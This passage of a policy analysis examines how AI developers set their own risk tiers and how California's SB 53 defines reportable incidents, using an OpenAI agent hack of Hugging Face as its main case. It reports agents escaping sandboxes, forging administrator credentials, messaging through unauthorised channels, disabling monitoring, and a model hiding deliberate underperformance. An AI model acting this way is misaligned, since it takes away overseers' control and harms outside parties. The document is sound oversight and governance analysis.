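| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
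| 3 September | Published the model's system card and released it |

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The company attributed a two-week pause to the Hugging Face hack, and a longer hold on its largest training run to the need for higher safety and security standards.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began when Astra became able to do what the definition describes, OpenAI continued developing a Critical model for some weeks. If it began when OpenAI decided on 1 September that the model was Critical, the company already had its safeguards ready and had no reason to halt. The framework does not make clear which reading is correct. But a company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold also decides the date, and OpenAI's formal rating came 25 days after its first warning.

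The promise was also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to approve them. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what a Critical standard would contain, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it rated Astra under the existing definition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework at the time.

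Under its original 2023 framework, OpenAI scored models after taking their safeguards into account. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and further develop only those that scored "high" or below. To release a model with critical abilities, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that lowered its score by two levels, to "medium". Under the 2025 version, which dropped the "medium" level, OpenAI judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

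OpenAI did accept real burdens, however. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and it limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. It also chose the higher rating when the evidence was mixed. According to OpenAI's system card, the company's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security firm that also tested the model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges.

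OpenAI could have relied on Irregular's results, or on the phrase "of all severity levels", to justify rating the model High. It did neither, and its public explanation of the rating paraphrased the definition without that phrase. This is good evidence that OpenAI was not simply trying to avoid the higher rating. But another company with the same results could have rated the model High and defended the decision.

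### September 2026: no published tiers

On 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under the Frontier Governance Framework for any major model since May. Those models included a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September. Their system cards instead rated them under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

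OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

The strength of the allegation depends on what OpenAI promised to publish. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it promises to estimate risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to document the results in a report on each model. It treats that report as the transparency report that SB 53 requires developers to publish. A reader could reasonably expect the published report to include the tiers, but OpenAI never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model. It may also have assigned tiers in its non-public reports to the EU's AI Office. The Midas Project has a good case that OpenAI has not done what its framework leads people to expect, but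 a weaker case that it has broken a definite promise.

For some risks, the omission makes little practical difference. A model that meets the Critical definition for cybersecurity also meets the Tier 3 definition, which is nearly identical. Astra's High rating in biology corresponds to Tier 2, which is defined in the same words.

Loss of control is different, because readers can't work out the tier themselves. To reach Tier 2, a model must have an impact broadly equal to a human expert's on long, complex tasks, and be able to evade detection "reliably" across a variety of tests. The system card shows that Astra usually escaped notice when told to do badly on a test and hide it, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Only OpenAI could judge with authority whether "usually" in one test and "sometimes" in another amount to "reliably", and it has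 not published a judgement.

Forlini describes the framework as setting different mitigations for each tier, but the framework doesn't contain any. If OpenAI had published a Tier 2 or Tier 3 rating for loss of control, the public would have learned how worried to be, but the rating wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to do anything in particular.

### Thresholds that changed at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

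Google DeepMind changed the wording of a threshold two months before releasing a model that might have crossed the old one. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared two versions of the company's framework. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the first cyber threshold if it helped attackers enough to cut the cost of a serious attack by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning to a tenth or less. In the September version, a model reaches the threshold if its help is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

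Google also changed the test by introducing a new set of 13 harder challenges. It said it had expected the old ones to become too easy to measure its models' growing abilities. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set, where earlier models had solved 6, but none in the new set.

Watchorn and Frederiksen argue that a model could have gone from above the threshold to below it without becoming any safer. That is possible, but the scores do not establish it, because a model that solves 11 challenges does not necessarily make an attack ten times cheaper. Replacing a test that models have nearly mastered is also good practice. The new wording is a greater concern because it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check. They could in principle check the old one by comparing the cost of an attack with and without the model, but for the new one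 they would have to estimate how much extra harm to expect and decide how much is severe. Since Google changed the definition and the test together, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the result.

Anthropic kept its thresholds but weakened what would happen if a model crossed one. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed the commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

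The argument may well be right, though Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar but narrower provision. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own safeguards, but it must say so publicly, judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

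Anthropic had already put its duties under SB 53 into a separate compliance document, so removing the pause commitment did not change its legal framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each made their strongest promise to stop in a voluntary policy that the company could rewrite.

### German banks that rated their own loans

Banks have also written the models that determine how strictly regulators treat them, and economists could measure the result. A bank must hold capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of its loans. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use standard risk weights or, with its supervisor's approval, its own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default. A lower estimate meant the bank had to hold less capital.

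A small difference in a bank's estimate of default risk can substantially change how much capital it must hold. Suppose a company loan of €1 million has two and a half years to run, and the bank would lose 45% of it in a default. If the bank estimates the yearly chance of default at 1.5%, the Basel II formula requires about €84,500 of capital. At 1%, it requires about €73,900, an eighth less.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the effect in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 European Central Bank working paper. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a single bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard weights at the same time. Comparing loans within the same bank let the researchers rule out the explanation that riskier banks had chosen the models.

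They found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard weights, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave their supervisors. Large banks, which could afford to build the models, gained a capital advantage and expanded their lending, taking business from smaller banks.

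Regulators later limited how much a bank could reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed on a floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, its required capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

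The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because developers' tiers get less outside scrutiny than the banks' models did. German supervisors approved the banks' models before use, while no official approves a developer's tiers under SB 53. Economists could also check the banks' estimates against a large number of real defaults, but catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for anyone to check a developer's tiers in this way. On the other hand, a bank that understates its risks can hold less capital against every loan, while a developer gains from understating a tier only if the correct tier would have placed a burden on it. It is unclear what burden a higher tier would bring under OpenAI's newer framework.

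A floor also needs an official alternative to the company's own calculation, which SB 53 lacks. The EU's compute threshold comes closest because it puts a model in the strictest class regardless of which tier the developer would choose, but it doesn't determine which safeguards the model needs.

### Trusting companies, and seeing their judgements

The best defence of letting companies write their own tiers is that nobody yet knows what the tiers should be. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. They leave open how much detail California should expect in a framework, and they expect the state to need stronger methods for evaluating models.

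The three disputes support part of this argument. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its rules only because OpenAI had published them, and the next legislature could learn from each dispute a phrase to avoid. But the approach also depends on officials verifying what companies claim, and in each dispute it was advocates and journalists who publicly compared OpenAI's conduct with its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI itself called for California's rules to go beyond disclosure.

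Martino Lena proposes a public list of judgement calls that companies would have to explain to the EU's AI Office. This would give officials a better starting point for verification. She doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards when the technology changes so fast. Her list would instead cover a model's whole life, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Officials could use the answers to compare companies, notice when one regularly differs from the rest, and challenge its reasons.

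Her examples include OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed the problem and relied mainly on the model's good behaviour in tests. More testing could show how often Astra evades a monitor, but not how much evasion is acceptable. The EU's code already asks companies to justify how they decide that a risk tier is acceptable, though it lets them largely decide how much to explain.

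A list of this kind would have helped most in February. If OpenAI had been required to record in advance what triggered its protections against misalignment, it would have had to decide what "in conjunction with" meant before it had a model to release. The list would have helped less in July, because OpenAI could have recorded its full definition of Critical and still declined to say whether a particular model met it. To get an answer, officials would need the power to demand a rating by a fixed date.

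The list would not stop a company from choosing a lenient threshold and explaining it well. Experience with banks suggests that disclosure should come with a minimum standard that the company doesn't control. A legislature could, for example, require basic safeguards for any model that passes an official test, whatever tier its developer assigns. Companies could still write stricter tiers and revise them as they learn more, but a public body would have to be able to write and run the test.

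## What counts as an incident: California's law and the Hugging Face hack

California lets developers write their own risk tiers, but the legislature wrote SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Developers first decide whether an event fits that definition, which gives them less freedom than they have over tiers. Even so, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the state said the event did not meet the act's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

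### Four kinds of incident

A developer must report an event that fits any of four descriptions in the act, whose text AGORA reproduces. One concerns a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of the model. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under this description until it led to death or injury.

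"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts as an incident under the act. This most naturally means harm that reaches the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Loss of control of a model counts as an incident under California's law if it causes death or bodily injury. Damage to data, computers or bank accounts counts only if it exceeds $1 billion, which makes it a catastrophe.

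Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exemption for evaluations is reasonable because developers deliberately tempt their models to deceive them, and if they had to report every successful deception, the most diligent testers would look the worst. But the exemption covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from a sealed environment after a researcher dared it to try. Any trickery in that escape would probably be exempt,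 because the researcher had asked for an escape. A test of whether a model can hack practice targets is different, because nobody has asked the model to get around the company's own controls.

The state's reporting form must ask why an incident qualifies, so a developer fills it in only after concluding that the event does. Members of the public can use the form too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

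### How the definition narrowed in 2025

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the main provisions of SB 53 on 9 July 2025. A week later, the bill went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection with a much wider definition of an incident, which appears in the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
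|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
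| Deception of the developer | Whenever it happens outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The legislature widened the part of the definition that covers catastrophes by halving the number of casualties required, but narrowed that part in other ways. The draft had counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and had included models that only assisted in a cyberattack. Under the enacted law, the model must carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. The exemption for evaluations was already in the July draft, so the later lobbying does not explain it.

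In September the same committee reviewed the amended bill. Its second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says a long list of changes was meant "to address opposition concerns". One change limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

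The committee does not say which groups wanted which changes. In a letter about the amended bill, the three associations still complained about incident reporting, but their complaint was about the deadline, since a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reports that the law became weaker after technology industry lobbying. There is good evidence that industry opposition produced the narrower definition, but it does not show which company or association, if any, asked for the requirement of death or injury.

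### The hack, by dates

OpenAI's models had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before anyone outside the company knew. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) reached the internet on 26 May during a training run that was supposed to keep it offline. A team at OpenAI noticed activity of this kind in late May. On 5 July, security staff dealing with a related outage did not understand its significance. They closed some of the gaps and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests, but by 8 July the agents were online again.

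OpenAI was running a difficult test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than on its commercial products, and some agents searched for the answers. On 9 July, one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud service. Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. They obtained some private data, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test material into a public collection. A stronger model, which OpenAI had built only for internal research, did most of the damage.

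Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without yet linking it to OpenAI. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published its first account the next day, calling the hack "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

Both sides of the later lawsuit give accounts in which Hugging Face noticed the hack first, but they disagree about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asserts that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face.

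On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used accounts at four other services during the hack, and a few more during other tests. The state's complaint lists other targets that the company and outsiders had since identified, including databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

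### Does the hack fit the definition?

OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models were probably large enough for SB 53 to cover them. Three of the act's four kinds of incident are easy to rule out. No published account describes the agents taking or altering a model's weights, nobody has reported a death or injury, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of its models, but the act also requires bodily harm for a loss of control to count as an incident.

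The July 2025 draft would probably have counted the hack as an incident. It covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and Hugging Face had private data copied and had to clean up after the break-in. The legislature deleted those words ten months before the hack, and without them the law probably doesn't cover it.

The difficult question is whether the agents used deception. They exchanged messages through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, and at one point they forged administrators' credentials on its network. Posing as an administrator is deceptive in the ordinary sense. But most of what the agents did was closer to breaking in than to lying, and a court might decide that deception under the act means something more like misleading the people in charge.

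KQED's report that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is probably too broad. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking of practice targets, but by its own account the agents departed from the tasks it had set. Some of the earlier escapes happened in training runs, which are not obviously evaluations.

The agents' conduct must also have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's August report makes that easier to argue, because it calls the hack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The act does not refer to any company's tiers, so the test does not depend on whether the models had reached OpenAI's own Critical tier.

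The state's conclusion that the hack fell below the threshold is therefore sound for three kinds of incident and debatable for the fourth. In practice, the state's view matters more than that debate, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under the act. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had informed law enforcement and other authorities about the hack. The definition therefore probably did more to keep officials from hearing about the escapes in May and June than about the hack.

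A later discovery may fit the definition better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These agents were in everyday use, not in an evaluation, so whether the discovery counts as an incident would depend mainly on how much risk they had demonstrated. The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public has no right to see whether OpenAI filed one.

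### OpenAI asks for a stronger law, and California sues

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger security throughout development. OpenAI had previously opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

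*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two doubts about OpenAI's motive. The company had already begun paying for the kind of safeguards it wants the law to require, at what it called "great cost", so a requirement would mostly raise competitors' expenses. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer. Both doubts are reasonable, but a legislature can judge the proposal on its merits, whatever OpenAI's motive.

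A bigger problem is that the state would learn little from monitoring alone. Monitoring would help developers notice more escapes, but they could keep most of what they found to themselves unless the legislature also widened the definition of an incident. The legislature also had little time to act, since its two-year session was due to end on 31 August, ten days after the post.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The complaint's title page cites two older laws but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, impose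 civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue.

The Unfair Competition Law suits the state's case because it doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Bonta argues that OpenAI misleadingly told the public that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight. Under that law, a court can find a statement misleading without proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. SB 53's ban on misleading statements, by contrast, exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

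OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Boone, it pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The reply is somewhat persuasive because OpenAI has disclosed more than the law required, and most of its competitors have disclosed no escapes.

Much of the dispute is about information that OpenAI would have had to report under a wider reporting duty. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. A coalition of attorneys general, including Attorney General Sunday of Pennsylvania,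 has also demanded more openness from OpenAI.

### The same events under other definitions

The agent's internet access in May was a warning, while the July hack did damage, so comparing them helps show how definitions of an incident differ.

| Definition | Internet access in May | Hugging Face hack in July |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | Unlikely to count | Not in the state's view; arguable as deception |
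| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Arguable as deception | Probably counts |
| New York's RAISE Act, final text | Unlikely to count | Same as SB 53 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Possibly counts | Probably counts |
| EU AI Act | Does not count | Counts if the harm was serious enough |
| EU Code of Practice | Unlikely to count | Probably counts for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OECD | A hazard | An incident |

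New York's final law covers essentially the same four kinds of incident as California's and differs mainly in its 72-hour deadline. The version that New York's legislature first passed was much broader. It also counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property damage far below $1 billion can therefore qualify, though the act does not put a figure on "serious". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity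 breach, and it names cyberattacks as an example. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, that deadline fell on 25 July.

European law has a different gap, because the act does not apply to research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the internal model that did most of the damage. The duty to report applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June and released in July. A company could in principle have to report a released model's smaller role in an incident but not an internal model's larger one.

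The most useful definitions in this group come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, though they are not legally binding. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The May escape easily fits the definition of a hazard, but none of the laws in force at the time clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about it.

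### Why a low count proves little

From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. The total could easily be small. It would be tempting to take a small total as good news, but a company's count depends on more than how safe its models are:

*R* = *N* × *d* × *f*

Here *R* is the number of reports, *N* the number of times a model does something dangerous, *d* the share of those events that the company notices, and *f* the share of noticed events that it judges to fit the definition.

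Suppose one developer's models escape 80 times in a year. The developer notices 40 of the escapes, decides that one fits the definition of an incident, and files one report. A second developer's models escape ten times. It notices nine of the escapes, decides that three fit, and files three reports. The second developer looks three times as dangerous, although its models escaped an eighth as often. Better monitoring could raise its count further.

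The value of *d* can be well below 100%, since the agents were active at Hugging Face for days before OpenAI knew. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many developers keep test models in check mainly with other AI systems or written instructions to the model. The value of *f* may be close to zero. If the state is right about the Hugging Face hack, a company could have 80 losses of control and properly report none.

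A lack of disclosures is just as hard to interpret. KQED notes that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had none, missed them, or chosen not to disclose them. California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal personal data from them, but it has no equivalent rule for a company whose model does the hacking. Crash-report thresholds for self-driving cars cause a similar problem.

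### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The crash taught aviation regulators the value of near-miss reports, and in 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA set up a system to collect them from every airline.

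The May escape was a warning of the same sort. If SB 53 had covered near misses, and its 15-day deadline had run from 26 May, a report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 29 May. It is hard to know how much a report would have helped. OpenAI's security staff missed the significance of the activity, and state officials might well have missed it too. But other developers that used similar test environments could have checked theirs.

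The American aviation reporting system works partly because reports are confidential and go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. SB 53 offers confidentiality but no protection from penalties, and it lets the attorney general pass reports to other agencies. The lawsuit may make companies even warier, because the state has quoted OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control against the company. Another developer might decide that it is safer not to keep such a list.

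Protecting companies that report incidents could let a careless company avoid penalties by reporting. A legislature could limit this by protecting only prompt reports of events that harmed nobody, and by keeping heavy penalties for concealment. The protection would then cover the May escape but not the Hugging Face hack.

### Triggers based on events

A law can also define an incident as a specific event, regardless of harm. It could require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, uses credentials that nobody gave it, or switches off its monitoring. An investigator can check most of these in the records, but honest experts may disagree about whether an event "materially increased catastrophic risk" because that is a forecast.

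A reporting rule needs careful wording because some triggers would depend on the developer's own rules. If a developer had to report whenever a model reached an off-limits network, it could cut its reports by putting fewer networks off limits. The measure would improve while the tests became less secure, another example of Goodhart's law. Unauthorized entry into an outsider's system is a better trigger because the outsider decides who has permission.

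The usual objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports, and this does happen. When Europe's strict duty to report data breaches took effect in 2018, Britain's data regulator soon found that about a third of the organisations ringing its helpline had nothing they needed to report. The economist Előd Takáts modelled how banks report suspected money laundering and showed that very high fines for missing a case can make the reports less useful. Banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything, so the authorities can no longer tell which cases matter.

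The number of AI incident reports looks manageable if only serious incidents must be reported. Eighty reports from one of the largest developers would be a modest load for a state office, and only a few large developers exist. A rule that covered every attempt to open a forbidden file would produce many more. If a company ran a million test sessions a month and agents tried something forbidden in one of every thousand, it would have to write 1,000 reports each month. A more sensible rule would require a prompt report when a model enters an outsider's system and a quarterly table of attempts that the company's controls contained. Lower fines for honest mistakes in classification would reduce the temptation to report everything.

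### Reports from victims and staff

Near-miss reporting and event triggers would not fully solve the sorting problem, because the company would still supply the reports. Victims have less reason to protect the developer's reputation. Hugging Face made its disclosure three days before OpenAI's alarm went off, though on 16 July it did not know who the attacker was. If Hugging Face had sent its evidence to the state, and the state could have required every large developer to check its records against that evidence, OpenAI might have found the connection sooner. SB 53 already lets the public submit reports but does not require the state to follow them up.

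Victims can report only attacks that reach them, so they could not have reported the escapes in May, but staff could have. The act protects employees who warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained the test machines and noticed something odd might not qualify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late amendments also removed protection for contractors, so outside testers and auditors are not covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the narrower eligibility.

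Restoring contractors would impose little burden and would help most against a company that was hiding something. It would help less with the kind of failure OpenAI described, because an employee has to recognise a danger before reporting it, and the team that saw the agents online in late May may not have realised what it was seeing. A rule that made the event itself reportable would not have depended on anyone at OpenAI recognising how serious it was.

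## Self-driving cars: disengagements and crash reports

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report on their own performance since 2014, ten years before the EU's AI Act entered into force. These reports are the longest public record of AI developers counting their own failures. In April 2026 the state dropped the main figure it collected, the number of disengagements, because officials no longer considered it the most meaningful measure of safety.

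During most tests, a safety driver sits behind the wheel while the software drives. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving mode switches off, usually because the driver has taken over.

### Which takeovers to count

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a reportable disengagement as one that occurred after a detected failure of the technology or "when the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to take control immediately. Each company sent the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly summary with its mileage and the cause of each disengagement.

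Safety drivers often take over as a precaution, so a company had to decide afterwards which takeovers had been necessary for safety. That depended on what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, used a simulator to estimate this (Fortune, 2016). Engineers replayed each takeover, predicted how the car and the people around it would have moved, and tried thousands of variations, according to Waymo's (2016) report to the DMV. This is a sensible way to find dangerous faults, but it makes the count depend partly on the company's own assumptions, such as how quickly a simulated pedestrian steps back.

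Suppose a company's cars drive one million miles and its safety drivers take over 500 times. If the company counts every takeover, it reports 2,000 miles per disengagement. If it counts only the 50 it judges necessary, it reports 20,000, although its cars are no safer.

Waymo had even more discretion over which disengagements to report. Its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times in 2016, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 124 of these disengagements over 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. If the full total was 5,000, Waymo would have reported about one in 40.

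Waymo also reported that its disengagement rate had fallen by 75% since the previous period. Nearly all of the drop was in failures that the cars' own checks detected, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Takeovers needed for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo said it set the thresholds for the checks conservatively, and the drop may well reflect better technology. But a company could get the same result by making its checks less sensitive.

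The California DMV has described its old disengagement rule in two ways. Waymo's report quotes the department as saying it wrote the definition so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If that were right, Waymo would have left thousands of events out of its report, but the text of the old rule supports Waymo.

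### How the count became a ranking

Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. In the 2019 figures from The Robot Report, Baidu led with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, with 12,221. Apple averaged around 118, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020).

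Baidu's figure had been 205 miles per disengagement a year earlier, TechNode (2020) noted. In 2019 its four cars drove only 108,300 miles and had six disengagements, so luck could have affected the figure a great deal. If the six were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Baidu's lead over Waymo would therefore have meant little even if both companies had counted the same way. They didn't have to, because each company could decide for itself when a driver should disengage, as the South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?* pointed out.

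A year later, Waymo and Cruise led with 29,945 and 28,520 miles per disengagement, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). Both had more than doubled their figures. Their cars may have improved that much, but their drivers may also have become less cautious, and outsiders had no way to tell.

The California DMV has warned against comparing companies, most recently in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), but people have done so anyway. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 figures to criticise Nuro, which recorded 244 disengagements over 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles the year before. Nuro's technology may have got worse, or the company may have tested it on harder roads.

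### Why companies and researchers distrusted it

Some of the harshest critics of the measure were companies near the top of the ranking. Waymo said in 2020 that it gave no relevant insight into what Waymo's system could do. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt said that companies limited disengagements on demonstration rides by choosing easy routes and avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians. His allegation is about demonstrations and does not establish that any company manipulated its official reports. But a company could improve its official figure the same way without breaking a rule, because a mile on an empty road counted as much as a mile in central San Francisco.

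Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by their disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because safety drivers feel under pressure. If that pressure makes a driver slower to take over, the measure makes testing more dangerous, a distortion that fits Campbell's law.

Companies had an interest in discrediting disengagement totals that could embarrass them, and the transport lawyer Jim McPherson called some of their objections disingenuous. But researchers reached similar conclusions. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argues that the totals often can't measure safety because they lack data on where and when the cars drove. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) says the definition of a disengagement was too imprecise to produce uniform reports. *When Compliance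 Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. Claims Journal reports that Arizona and Florida became popular for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements.

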